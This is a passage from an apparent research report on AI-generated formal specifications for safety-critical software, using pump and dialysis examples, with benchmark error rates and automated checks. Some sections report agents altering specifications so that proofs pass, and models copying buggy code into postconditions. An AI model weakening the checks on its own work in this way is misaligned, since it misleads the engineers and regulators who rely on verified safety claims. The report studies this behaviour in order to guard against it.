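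The project's stated limits also show why the reviewer needs to know the field. VPNLab lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and leaks through timing or power use as outside the proof, which also assumes that the underlying cryptography is sound. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the verified program was a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages and did not contain all of Signal's library. An expert in Lean could confirm that the theorems cover what the list implies, but judging whether timing leaks can acceptably be left out takes someone who knows how attackers break encryption.

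### If the expert becomes a bottleneck

Unread specifications can already help find bugs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub workflow in which agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems with almost no human involvement. The agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing projects and found real bugs in one of them, the autopilot software for a drone. A manufacturer that had to wait for an expert before starting might never look for such bugs.

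Mandatory review would apply only when a safety case cites a proof as evidence that some fault is absent. Manufacturers could still use as many unreviewed specifications as they liked to find bugs, because engineers can confirm a bug by running the code, whether or not the specification that led them to it was faithful.

A company may pay for formal analysis partly because a regulator will give weight to the proof, and may rely on testing instead if expert review makes the proof too expensive. Suppose (all these figures are invented) that 80 of 100 manufacturers would use formal analysis without mandatory review, and that it would catch 60% of their serious design faults. With mandatory review it would catch 90%, but only 30 manufacturers would use it. If all 100 start with the same number of faults, formal analysis catches 48% of the total (0.8 × 0.6) without mandatory review and 27% (0.3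 × 0.9) with it. Mandatory review would lead to more faults being caught only if at least 54 of the 80 manufacturers kept using formal analysis.

The calculation leaves out false confidence. A manufacturer with an impressive proof of a weak formula may do less testing, and a regulator may ask fewer questions. Either would lower the 60%, perhaps by a lot. Nobody knows the real figures, so the argument is a better reason to watch what manufacturers do under a strict rule than to reject one.

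Critics also object that the compulsory reviewer may not know the hazard. Suppose the invented infusion pump can run at 5 to 1,000 mL an hour. In the one second the requirement allows before stopping, it could push about 0.0014 mL of air at the slowest setting and 0.28 mL at the fastest, 200 times as much. A formal methods expert might confirm that the formula is faithful to the requirement and never ask whether one second is right for both settings. Supporters can meet this objection by also requiring a domain expert, but that makes the review more expensive.

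### Accepting whatever passes the checks

Nobody appears to defend relying on automated checks alone for safety-critical systems, so the case for it here is a reconstruction. Syme's workflow comes closest in practice, but its purpose is to explore what agents can do, and it comes with no claim about safety cases. Some of the reasoning comes from *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), in which a formal methods specialist who worked with a fleet of AI agents calls verification by humans costly and impractical, partly because much of it has to be redone when requirements change. The specialist finds that, at the speed AI works, the output is usable only because machines check it, but does not claim that one person's experience generalises.

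If this argument were extended from proofs to specifications, a company would fix a set of tests that every specification must pass before generating any. A solver would confirm that the formula does not contradict itself and that its trigger can occur. The formula would have to accept several designs known to be good and reject many known to be bad. Different models would translate the requirement separately, and a solver would search for any history that one formula accepts and another rejects. Fatigue would not affect these tests, and the company could run them again after every update.

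The company can also measure how well its tests work by planting 300 faults in good specifications and counting how many the tests miss. If they catch all 300, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1% of such faults, because tests with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). Few companies could run 300 such trials on their human reviewers.

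Experience with human audits gives the argument some support. Axiom, a company that verifies cryptographic software, describes a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that could have let someone counterfeit unlimited coins because a check against double spending lacked one constraint. The flaw went undetected through four years of testing and audit until one of Anthropic's models found it in 2026. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a *Wired* report that DeepMind's system correctly identified known flaws in earlier versions of Signal. VPNLab reports that DeepMind's team put two long-fixed bugs back into the code, and that the system proved the result insecure each time. A specification too weak to exclude those bugs would have failed this test.

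Supporters of mandatory review would object that the 1% figure applies only to faults like the ones someone chose to plant. If nobody thinks to include a pump whose alarm fails while air is in the line, the formula with the extra "∧ alarm" in its trigger could pass every test. Choosing the bad designs requires much of the judgement that the checks were supposed to replace. The Zcash example has a similar limitation, because a security researcher had directed the model to the right place in a targeted review.

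Automated checks would be enough when a trusted formal statement already exists. After Anthropic had Claude formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a tool could compare the theorem Claude had proved with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so nobody had to check whether Claude had understood the English. Safety requirements rarely come with such a reference statement, although a manufacturer has one when it reuses a reviewed formula in its next pump.

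### Putting the question to a domain expert

People who favour review by domain experts want tools that produce questions about concrete scenarios. For example, a nurse who cannot read `G(air → F[0,1](stopped W reset))` can still say whether it is acceptable that the sensor reports air at 2.0 seconds, someone presses reset at 2.5, and the pump never stops. If the nurse says no, they have found the fault introduced by deleting one word from the formula.

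A solver can generate questions for the expert by comparing candidate formulas. Given two candidates, it searches for a history that satisfies one but not the other, and the tool shows the expert this history and asks whether it should be allowed. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate. If every question splits the remaining candidates evenly, ten answers are enough to choose among 1,024. But the procedure can only choose among formulas that people or models have proposed, so it can't expose a misreading that all of them share.

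NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, avoids having a model write the formula at all. An engineer writes the requirement in FRETish, a restricted English with a fixed set of slots. A sentence must name a component and a response, joined by "shall". It may also have a scope (such as an operating mode), a condition and a timing phrase. Part of the pump requirement would become:

*When air, the pump shall within 1 second satisfy stopped.*

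FRET parses the sentence and rejects it if it doesn't fit the grammar. It selects a formula template based on the types of scope, condition and timing, then inserts the engineer's variables. The same sentence always produces the same formula. Researchers have used a theorem prover to prove that the formulas match the defined meaning of FRETish, so experts don't need to repeat that check for each requirement. FRET also displays an explanation and a diagram, and a simulator lets the engineer test which histories the requirement allows. The engineer then links the variables to signals in the design and exports the formula to a verifier.

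This removes errors in translating the sentence into logic, but the engineer can still write the wrong sentence. The pump must also stay stopped until a reset. Each sentence has only one slot for timing, so the engineer might add another sentence, *When stopped, the pump shall until reset satisfy stopped*. That is too strong, because even after an ordinary dose ended, the pump could not begin the next one until somebody pressed reset.

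In FRETish, a "when" condition triggers the response only at the moment it becomes true. If a clinician presses reset while a bubble is still in front of the sensor, *air* has stayed true, so the condition does not trigger again and the sentence allows the pump to run. "Whenever" would require the response for as long as air was present. The two words are nearly interchangeable in conversation, so supporters of mandatory review can reasonably say that plain-looking English may give a domain expert too much confidence. But learning the meaning of a few dozen phrases is much easier than learning temporal logic, and a language model can draft the FRETish, which leaves the expert to compare two English sentences.

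Companies use Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon's Bedrock service for building AI applications, to check a chatbot's answers against written policies. A hospital policy, for example, might let a nurse restart a pump after an air alarm only after inspecting the line. A language model translates the policy into formal logic, and the user is asked to review the translation. The checks don't verify devices, but the same method of review could be used for device specifications.

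1. The hospital uploads the policy. A model extracts variables, each with a description in English (*restart allowed*, *line inspected*), and logical rules that connect them (if restart is allowed, then someone has inspected the line).
2. A user who knows the policy reads the variables and rules and corrects them.
3. The user tries sample questions and answers, and judges whether scenarios generated from the rules should be possible.
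4. When the chatbot later answers a nurse's question, language models translate the exchange into the same variables. A solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on facts that nobody has supplied. If the translations disagree too much, the service reports the answer as ambiguous.

The user still has to notice what the model left out. Suppose the policy's last page says that any pump that has alarmed twice must go to maintenance, and the model missed this. Every rule on the screen would be correct, but the solver could still approve an answer telling the nurse to restart the pump for the third time. The user also has to judge whether the descriptions are clear enough for later translations, and whether the policy itself is good.

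A formal methods expert reading the same screen might also miss the omission, because finding it requires comparing the rules with the document. The domain expert may well be the better reviewer for faults of this kind. Supporters of mandatory review have a stronger point about how formulas interact. An assumption in one place can disable a requirement in another, as happened with the dialysis machine's pressure margin, and restating each formula separately in English does not reveal this.

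### Reading the dangerous ones and sampling the rest

Under tiered review, a company ranks its safety claims by the harm that would follow if they were false. A formal methods expert reads every specification behind the most serious claims and a random sample of the others, and reads more if the sample turns up faults. Safety standards already set stricter requirements where the risk is higher. Amazon seems to use proof in a similar way in places. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook of Amazon says the company has extended Lean-based proofs to the protocols that keep data safe in its most critical databases.

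How much a sample reveals depends on its size. If a share *p* of a large set of specifications is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one faulty specification is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If 5% of the generated specifications are faulty, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty specification, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. If only 1% are faulty, a 95% chance requires a sample of 299. These figures assume that the expert recognises every fault in the sample. A company with 10,000 generated specifications could save a great deal of work by having an expert review a sample, but Kim and colleagues verified only 20 formulas for their pump. If one of 20 is faulty, a sample of five has a 25% chance of including it, so the expert might as well read all 20.

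Sampling works better when the specifications don't change afterwards. Spiwack's agent altered specifications to get proofs through, and Spiwack warns that readers tend to miss a changed statement among many updated proofs. *Are we formal proofs yet?* proposes keeping the statements that matter visually separate from the proofs, so that changes stand out. An expert could then read the important specifications once and afterwards read only the changes. The company would need to draw its sample after the agents had finished, because any later changes would go unchecked.

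Supporters of mandatory review can object that a company doesn't always know which specifications are dangerous. The dialysis machine's pressure margin looks like a routine statement about normal operation, so a company would probably rank it low, and the expert might never learn that it had disabled the emergency stop. Any assumption that a proof uses should therefore rank at least as high as the most serious claim that depends on that proof. A program can trace those connections, though the expert will then have to review some formulas that look routine.

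## How often generated specifications misstate the requirement

The right rule for expert review depends on how often models misstate requirements. If they misstated one in ten thousand, an expert could read specifications for years without finding a fault. Sampling would be pointless if they misstated one in three, because someone would have to read every specification anyway. Published error rates range from under 3% to about 75%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks researchers set and how they marked the answers.

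### Contest problems

Programming contest problems are convenient for testing whether a generated specification matches the requirement. A typical problem states an exact requirement in a couple of hundred words of English, and contest sites have collected many test cases that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from one such site, Codeforces, and asked six models to write a precondition and a postcondition for each in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The models worked as agents, with documentation, a worked example, three sample tests and the verifier's error messages, but no finished program to copy from. They were limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

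To grade the specifications, the researchers compiled each one into a program that accepts or rejects test cases. They ran it on valid and invalid inputs and on correct and wrong outputs, with an average of about 230 cases per problem. Many of the harder cases were "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions. A specification failed if its program misjudged any case.

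Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 77.8% of the problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models passed between 21.5% and 25.5%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

Some failures in this test aren't misstated requirements. Many of the open models' specifications didn't compile, so nobody could cite them in a safety case. Specifications that compile but accept too much are more worrying. Codex's specifications accepted every valid input and correct output on 76.6% of problems, but on about a quarter of those problems they also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. For Gemini, the share was about one in eighteen. Accepting a wrong output is more dangerous than accepting an invalid input. One specification, for instance, accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem asked for pairs without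 one.

Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems where its specification was wrong and its code could be fairly tested. In these 153 cases, it had apparently understood the English but failed to express it in logic. This is mildly reassuring about the danger that a model will repeat the same misreading in both code and specification. But Codex wrote the two in separate attempts, and an agent that writes both in one conversation could still carry a mistake from one to the other.

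*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) found similar results on a larger benchmark, testing ten models on 1,006 programming problems from Codeforces and LeetCode. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%. These rates are less precise than they look. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier results from the same benchmark, when its main set had 946 problems, in which GPT-5.5 scored 48.31% on specifications. A gap of nine points between two studies may therefore mean little.

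### When the code is wrong

An engineer verifying a pump will probably show the model the pump's control software, because a proof needs details of the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the code shown to the model contains a bug.

Three models each received contest problems and C programs written by human contestants, without being told whether the programs worked. For each program, the model had to write a specification in ACSL, a notation for C programs, and the verifier Frama-C then checked the program against it. The benchmark covers 500 problems and has 1,403 programs, of which 500 are correct and 903 are wrong. If the specifications are faithful, the verifier should reject all 903 wrong programs.

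| Model | Faithful specifications, out of 903 | Wrong programs that passed | Passed because the specification repeated the bug | Passed because the specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (24.6%) | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24.3%) | 69 | 36 | 33 |

Most of the remaining specifications had syntax errors, rejected the program for the wrong reason, or could not be classified by the researchers' method, which ran each specification on up to 40 test cases. The method was lenient because it counted a specification as faithful if the specification caught more than 40% of the program's failing runs, no matter how many good runs it also rejected. But it undercounted correct specifications from GPT-5.5, because it often couldn't classify that model's elaborate specifications. When people examined 50 of the model's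 specifications by hand, they judged 15 correct, while the automatic method had found 7. The researchers had also switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, so the same models could probably do better with it on.

The paper gives a small example of how a specification can come to follow the code. The task is to count the cells in the nth version of a diamond-shaped figure that grows by one layer at each step. When GPT-5.5 was given only a correct program, it copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the problem text, it defined the figure layer by layer, as the text does, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. Copying did no harm here because the program was correct, but if the program had wrongly computed 2n(n − 1) + 2, a copied postcondition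 would have passed just as easily.

Across the 500 correct programs, specifications written from the code alone also passed verification more often (22.7%) than those written from the code and the requirement together (18.5%). Ranking models by how many of their specifications pass therefore partly rewards them for ignoring the requirement.

These counts also allow a rough estimate of what a successful proof is worth when a model wrote the specification. GPT-5.5's specifications led the verifier to accept 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.65% of the wrong ones. On the scale that Bloomfield and Rushby use for evidence, the verifier's acceptance of a program scores

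`(0.252 − 0.0365) / (0.252 + 0.0365)`

or about 0.75, which is good support for the claim that the program is correct. DeepSeek's specifications score 0.34 and GPT-5.4-mini's 0.23. Put another way, if half of all programs were wrong to begin with, about one in eight of those accepted under GPT-5.5's specifications would be wrong, and nearly four in ten under GPT-5.4-mini's.

Most of the false passes came from simple programs without loops. Of the benchmark's 193 wrong programs without loops, GPT-5.4-mini's specifications let 63 through (33%), DeepSeek's 46 (24%) and GPT-5.5's 18 (9%). Programs with loops seldom passed, right or wrong, because the proofs were too hard. This matters for safety cases because false passes were most common among the programs most likely to be proved.

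Wang and colleagues then tried a more careful procedure. The model first worked out preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, and only then saw the code and the verifier's feedback. It could revise its specification up to three times, and a second model could stop the revisions even if the proof still failed. Across the three models, the share of wrong programs that received a faithful specification rose from 25.0% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5's rate peaked after the first revision and then fell, and the researchers suspect that further repair can make a specification match the faulty code more closely. That would be the same danger described earlier for loops that rewrite the formula until the design passes.

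### Bug reports from real projects

Unlike contest problems, bug reports usually leave out some of what a solver needs to know. Ma and colleagues used 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 received a bug report and the project's code, and had to write a specification of the corrected behaviour and a small program that satisfied it. Three language models acting as auditors then tried to find flaws in each specification by running candidate programs through the verifier. A specification passed only if a majority of the auditors accepted it on all five properties they checked.

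The paper's abstract gives a pass rate of 56% for the specifications, while a table in the appendix lists 1,002 failures among 1,997 specifications, a pass rate of just under 50%. The 56% is the average over three verification languages, in which Claude passed on 46.0% (Nagini), 60.0% (Velvet) and 61.4% (Lean) of the 500 tasks. The appendix figures come from Nagini alone, pooled over four runs of the same 500 tasks, excluding three attempts that produced no specification to audit. Those four runs had pass rates between 48.0% and 50.8%, so none matches the 46.0% in the main text, but the difference is too small to affect the paper's argument.

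The most common fault was omission. Averaged over the three languages, 42.5% of the specifications left out some of the behaviour that the bug report called for. Ma and colleagues call this a failure of "faithfulness", using the word more narrowly than this report does. Claude did much better on the functions it described. Between 2.8% and 5.6% of the specifications would have let a buggy version of such a function pass, and between 11% and 16% were too strong.

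For the infusion pump, the equivalent would be a correct formula for "stops within 1 second" and no formula for "stays stopped until a clinician resets it". A reviewer who read only the formulas would not notice the omission, just as with the rule missing from the hospital policy.

The results also varied from run to run. Claude's specification passed in all four Nagini runs on 118 tasks, in none on 139, and in only some on the other 243, nearly half the total. A company that regenerates its specifications with each software update therefore can't assume the new version is as good as the one somebody checked.

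In another experiment, the auditors' verdicts on specifications predicted whether the accompanying bug fixes worked, which is some reason to trust the verdicts even though the auditors were models. Claude wrote each specification and fix together, and the auditors examined only the specification. They rejected 92.3% of the specifications when the fix later failed the project's tests, and 50.5% when it passed. The second figure is still high, perhaps because the auditors were too strict or because Claude often fixed a bug properly but described only part of the fix in the specification.

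The pass rate fell to between 31.0% and 49.2% on a second set of tasks, in which the average fix touched nine functions instead of two.

### The favourable evidence

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) report the best results in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. They used CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming exercises in which the model must state in Lean what each function should do. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 exercises (98.8%).

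That figure counts a problem as solved if Claude succeeded in any of three runs, one of which allowed up to four candidates. The results of single runs are more relevant to a company that generates each specification once. In those, Claude succeeded on 91.3% of the problems with bare instructions and 97.5% with written guidance and worked examples. GPT-5.4 scored 84.5% and 87.0% under the same two conditions, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 75.2% and 76.4%.

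Whether a specification counted as valid depended partly on the agent's own judgment. CLEVER supplies a reference specification for each problem, and a fresh copy of the same agent tried to prove that the generated specification was equivalent to it. When the proof failed, the agent had to decide whether the fault lay in the generated specification, in the reference, or in an English description that allowed both readings. The researchers inspected Claude's reasoning and found it reliable. The CLEVER team accepted every complaint about its references, 80 of which contained errors, but didn't review the generated specifications.

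A stricter count includes only the problems with a sound reference and requires a completed proof of equivalence. By this count, Claude scores 72.5% with bare instructions and 70.0% with guidance. This count is too harsh because it fails any specification based on a different but defensible reading of the problem. The agent's judgement on the same problems gives 87.5% and 95.0%, and the true rate probably lies between the two counts. The agent blamed Claude's specification in only ten cases in the first run and two in the second. Most of the faults in Claude's specifications were missing constraints, which can let incorrect programs pass.

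In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, Claude received a finished specification and had to prove that its bug fix satisfied it. Claude hardly ever deleted a clause to make the proof easier. In each of four runs, it kept at least 99.8% of the 7,079 clauses in the supplied specifications. Out of 2,000 submissions, one altered a clause and still passed. This weakens the argument that an agent under pressure to finish a proof will rewrite the specification, at least when someone else wrote it.

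The evidence is less clear when the agent writes the statement itself. Auditors rejected 63.6% of the specifications that Claude wrote in Nagini when it also had to deliver a working fix, compared with about half when the specification was the main product. But a stronger model audited the first group, so stricter marking may explain some of the difference.

All of these rates come from models that newer ones have replaced. Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for Asymptotic and tested its verifier, used a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. They took VeriContest's existing specifications, restated them in their own notation and turned them into 1,325 theorems in Lean. A conventional translation program restated 768 of the specifications and Claude restated the other 239. Tests, and reviews by an agent where tests wouldn't work, found no restatement that was wrong or weakened. Claude then proved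 every theorem. A few months earlier, GPT-5.5, working in Verus, had produced an accepted proof for 13.95% of the problems.

This shows that a recent model can translate one formal notation into another without changing the meaning, but Claude started from specifications that experts had already reviewed, so the result doesn't show how well it translates English into logic. Models that have improved so much at proof may well have improved at specification too, in which case the older rates are too pessimistic.

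Better provers could also let more wrong programs pass verification. In Wang and colleagues' study, 156 of GPT-5.5's specifications accepted most of the faulty runs they were tested on, but the program still failed verification. Some of those failures may have happened only because Frama-C's solvers couldn't finish the proof within 30 seconds, and with a stronger prover those wrong programs would pass.

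### Why the rates differ

| Study | Task | Model | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sosso and colleagues | Short exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 | An agent judged the reading admissible | 91.3–97.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Contest problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right verdict on every test | 77.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Contest problems | GPT-5.5 | Mainly tests with right and wrong outputs | 57.2% |
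| Ma and colleagues | Bug reports | Claude Opus 4.8 | A panel of models accepted five properties | 46.0–61.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Contest problems with wrong code | GPT-5.5 | Verifier rejected the code, and tests supported the specification | 26.0% |

The studies used different models, but two models appear twice. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than nine in ten of CLEVER's exercises but on only 51.1% of Agarwal and colleagues' problems. GPT-5.5 scored 57.2% when given only a problem description and 26.0% when also given a faulty program. Since each comparison involves a single model, the conditions must account for most of the difference.

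The difference is partly due to difficulty. CLEVER's exercises are single functions of the kind beginners write, while a contest problem might ask for the most valuable stretch of a list of 300,000 numbers, with a charge that depends on the length of the stretch. Agarwal and colleagues found that success fell as the contest site's difficulty rating rose. The budget probably lowered success too. In that study, Claude's specifications gave the right verdict on only about 70% of valid inputs, which are usually the easiest cases, while those from the other two leading models did so on over 90%. Many of Claude's specifications may have failed to run.

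Stricter testing also lowers the measured success rate. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, including tests that a specification should reject lowered Codex's score by nearly 19 points. More tests of any kind lowered the score, though each extra test had less effect than the one before. An LLM judge would have given higher scores, since it approved about a quarter of the faulty specifications in the same study. The CLEVER figures rest partly on a judgement of this kind, which is a reason to trust them less than the contest figures.

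A model needs to see the code to write the intermediate conditions that a proof depends on. When Wang and colleagues provided only the requirement and the function's signature, just 9.3% of the specifications for correct programs passed. But the code also shows the model an answer, which may be wrong. A company could get some of the benefit with less of the risk by having one agent write the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, then having another agent see the code and add the rest without changing them. Wang and colleagues' two-stage procedure was close to this, but it allowed those conditions to change. Without the later revisions, it raised the number of wrong programs that received a faithful specification only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts.

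### From contests to safety requirements

The evidence on safety requirements described earlier consists mostly of individual faults, such as GPT-5 mini leaving out a prohibition. Bloomfield's translation experiment produced a rate, but it used claims from safety cases and a very limited logical language. The contest figures are far more precise, but using them here would mean applying results from contest problems to safety requirements.

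One reason benchmark error rates may overestimate the errors in safety requirements is that these requirements are often logically simple. The pump formula fits on one line, while a contest postcondition may have to define the best of many thousands of possible answers. The pump requirement is closer in size to a CLEVER exercise, and models do well on those.

In other respects, the contest figures look too optimistic. Wang and colleagues warn that contest problems are more detailed and less ambiguous than industrial requirements. Even in CLEVER, thirteen problems had a sound reference specification that no generated specification matched, because the short English description allowed another reading. The most common cause of such mismatches was ambiguity about what should happen at the edge of the permitted inputs. The dialysis machine's overlapping limits pose the same sort of problem, but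 a wrong choice there could affect a patient.

Contest specifications also describe a program that takes an input, returns an answer and stops. They have no equivalent of the "until" operator, so success on them is weak evidence of how well a model handles temporal logic. Contest problems come with hundreds of test cases that can expose a bad specification, but someone has to write the test cases for a pump requirement.

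The bug reports are probably the closest match to safety requirements, because they are short, leave things out and concern software that already exists. The specifications generated from them mainly failed by covering only part of the required behaviour, which could plausibly also happen in a safety case built from a long requirements document. But bug reports are informal complaints from users, and engineers write safety requirements more carefully, so Claude's 46% to 61% shouldn't be read as a forecast for medical devices.

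Even at the most favourable rate, a device with many requirements would often have at least one unfaithful formula. Suppose a pump needs 20 formulas, the number that Kim and colleagues verified, and each has the same independent chance of being faithful. If that chance is 97.5%, Claude's best single run on CLEVER, all 20 will be faithful about 60% of the time (0.975 to the power of 20). At 77.8%, the best contest result, all 20 will be faithful less than 1% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in the harder requirements, which would raise both figures somewhat. But for a 95% chance that all 20 are faithful, each formula would need about a 99.7% chance, and no single run in these studies came close.

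## What automated checks catch and what they miss

Those error rates are for specifications as the models wrote them. A company would run checks before citing a specification in a safety case, so a regulator needs to know how many of those that pass are still wrong. The available checks range from parsing, which needs only the formula, to comparing the formula with one that experts already trust.

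The six faulty pump formulas from the first section contain errors for each check to find. Five are too weak. One requires the pump to stop only if the alarm is sounding, one has no deadline, one lets the pump restart without a reset, one accepts an early press of the reset button in place of stopping, and one assumes that air never enters the line. The sixth is too strong because it requires the pump to stop instantly.

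### Checks that need only the formula

A parser checks whether a formula is grammatical. A type checker also checks whether each symbol has the right kind of value, so it would reject "air > 3" because *air* is either true or false. All six faulty formulas pass both checks.

These checks catch some errors. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 245 wrong specifications in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, and 54 of them (22%) failed to compile. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, planted errors in mathematical statements written in Lean, and type checking caught 11.4% of them. It caught 31% of the errors that changed an object's type, but no more than 7% of any other kind tested separately.

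A consistency test uses a solver to search for a history that satisfies the formula. If none exists, the formula contradicts itself and no pump could meet it. A vacuity test uses the solver to search for a history that fits the engineers' assumptions and also meets the trigger condition. No such history exists for the formula that assumes air never occurs, so this test catches that fault. It would also have flagged the dialysis machine's emergency stop, which another requirement had made impossible to trigger.

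Engineers can run another vacuity test after a proof succeeds. They replace the required response with something impossible, such as a pump that is stopped and running at once, and repeat the proof. If the proof succeeds again, the trigger never occurs in their model of the pump, so the original proof did not show how the pump responds to air.

The other five faulty formulas pass all of these tests. For example, the formula that depends on the alarm has a trigger that can occur, because air can enter the line while the alarm is sounding. A vacuity test can also flag a correct formula, because engineers sometimes write a requirement for an event that another safeguard should prevent. Somebody has to decide whether that was the intention.

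Mohammad and Sheikh give an example of a wrong statement that no test of this sort would flag. The original theorem is that a continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) has a maximum, meaning that some point has a value at least as high as every other point's. Swapping "some" and "every" changes this to "for every point, some point has a value at least as high", which is trivially true because that can be the same point. A prover accepts the swapped statement immediately, although it has nothing to do with maxima.

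Another check rejected any statement that an automatic prover failed to prove, and it caught 41.2% of the planted errors. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this figure for type checking.) The method works because a true theorem often becomes false when a condition is left out. A pump requirement can be true or false only of a particular pump, so the nearest equivalent is to test the formula on a controller that engineers already trust. A good controller whose motor takes 0.3 seconds to halt would fail the instant-stop formula, which would show that the formula is wrong.

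### Known good and bad cases

For the next check, someone writes histories of the pump and labels each as allowed or forbidden. A program evaluates the formula on each history and reports any result that differs from the label. Agarwal and colleagues graded specifications for contest problems this way.

Whether a test catches a faulty formula depends heavily on the history chosen. In the most obvious bad history, the sensor reports air, the alarm sounds, nobody presses reset and the pump's motor keeps running. Five of the six faulty formulas correctly reject this history, so it exposes only the one that assumes air never occurs. Exposing each of the others takes a more specific history.

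| Fault in the formula | History that exposes it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the alarm | Air arrives, the alarm stays silent and the pump keeps running | Forbidden |
| Has no deadline | The pump stops 10 seconds after air arrives and stays stopped | Forbidden |
| Allows a restart | The pump stops after 0.5 seconds, then restarts without a reset once the bubble has passed | Forbidden |
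| Accepts an early reset | A bubble passes the sensor, someone presses reset 0.5 seconds later and the pump never stops | Forbidden |
| Demands an instant stop | The pump stops 0.3 seconds after air arrives and stays stopped | Allowed |

An engineer who worked through the requirement phrase by phrase would probably think of the late stop and the restart. The silent alarm is easier to miss because the requirement never mentions an alarm.

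Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their results would change with fewer cases. Measured success fell steeply over the first 25 to 50 cases in each category and then levelled off, so a few dozen varied cases may be enough to find most of the faults that a much larger set would. But the levelling off shows only that the later cases repeated the earlier ones. Adding more cases like them would not reveal a fault that none of them tests. The researchers valued the contestants' hacks partly because earlier work had found language models poor at breaking programs that are almost correct.

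Tests written by people have gaps too. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes for 500 reported bugs, and 85.0% of the fixes passed every hidden test. Auditors then searched for new tests that the project's own fix would pass and Claude's would fail. Only 58.2% of the bugs had a fix that survived this search.

### Mutation, and many checks together

Mutation generates bad cases automatically. Given a correct program and a specification it satisfies, a tool makes copies of the program with one small change in each. The verifier then tries to prove each copy, or mutant, against the specification. If a mutant that behaves incorrectly still passes, the specification is too weak.

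Suppose the pump's controller has one instruction that stops the motor when the sensor reports air and another that keeps it stopped until a reset. If the second instruction is deleted, the pump restarts by itself, and this mutant passes under the formula that allows restarts. A mutant that takes longer to stop the motor passes under the formula that lacks a deadline, which exposes the omission. Every mutant passes under the formula that assumes there is no air.

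Mutation testing would probably miss the formula that depends on the alarm. The mutant needed to expose it is a pump that stops only when the alarm sounds, and no single small change to code that never checks the alarm produces that. Engineers also cannot require every mutant to fail, because some are still good pumps. For example, a pump that stops after 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3 should pass. Ma and colleagues, who change one operator at a time, ask for a high rejection rate.

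Mutation is one of about a dozen checks, which they call gates, that they applied to every specification in SWE-Proof. Translated roughly into the terms used here, the main ones work like this:

1. The verifier must prove the corrected code against the specification, which guards against a specification that is too strong.
2. The verifier must fail to prove the code that still contains the bug.
3. It must also fail on most mutants of the corrected code.
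4. A scan rejects proofs that use a placeholder for a missing step.
5. Language models acting as auditors look for inputs on which the specification disagrees with the project's code, and try to build wrong programs that satisfy the specification.
6. The auditors also write a set of programs, label each one right or wrong, and run the verifier on them. If the verifier disagrees with a label, the specification goes back for revision.
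7. Other gates test the assumptions behind the proof by running the real functions, and compare the verified code with the project's code on at least 100,000 inputs.

The sixth gate requires an auditor to produce a program that anyone can run through the verifier, which is better evidence than an opinion. The second gate could help a pump manufacturer that has kept records of past defects. If an earlier pump kept pumping after its speaker failed, checking its software against the formula would immediately expose the dependence on the alarm.

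However, the gates need a lot of reference material. When SWE-Proof was built, the agent that wrote its specifications could see the correct fix, the buggy code and human-written tests. A manufacturer might have equivalents for a pump that has been on the market for years, but not for a new design. When Claude wrote specifications without seeing the fix, only about half passed a similar audit.

One gate also treats the project's corrected code as the standard of correctness, so any disagreement between the code and the specification is counted as an error in the specification. That is reasonable for building a benchmark from bugs with known fixes. In a safety case, the disagreement may instead reveal a defect in the code.

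### Translating the formula back into English

When there is no trusted program, a company can test whether a formula keeps its meaning when translated into English and back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett had a language model turn a rule into logic, turn the logic back into English without seeing the original, and turn that English into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent by searching for any situation in which they give different answers.

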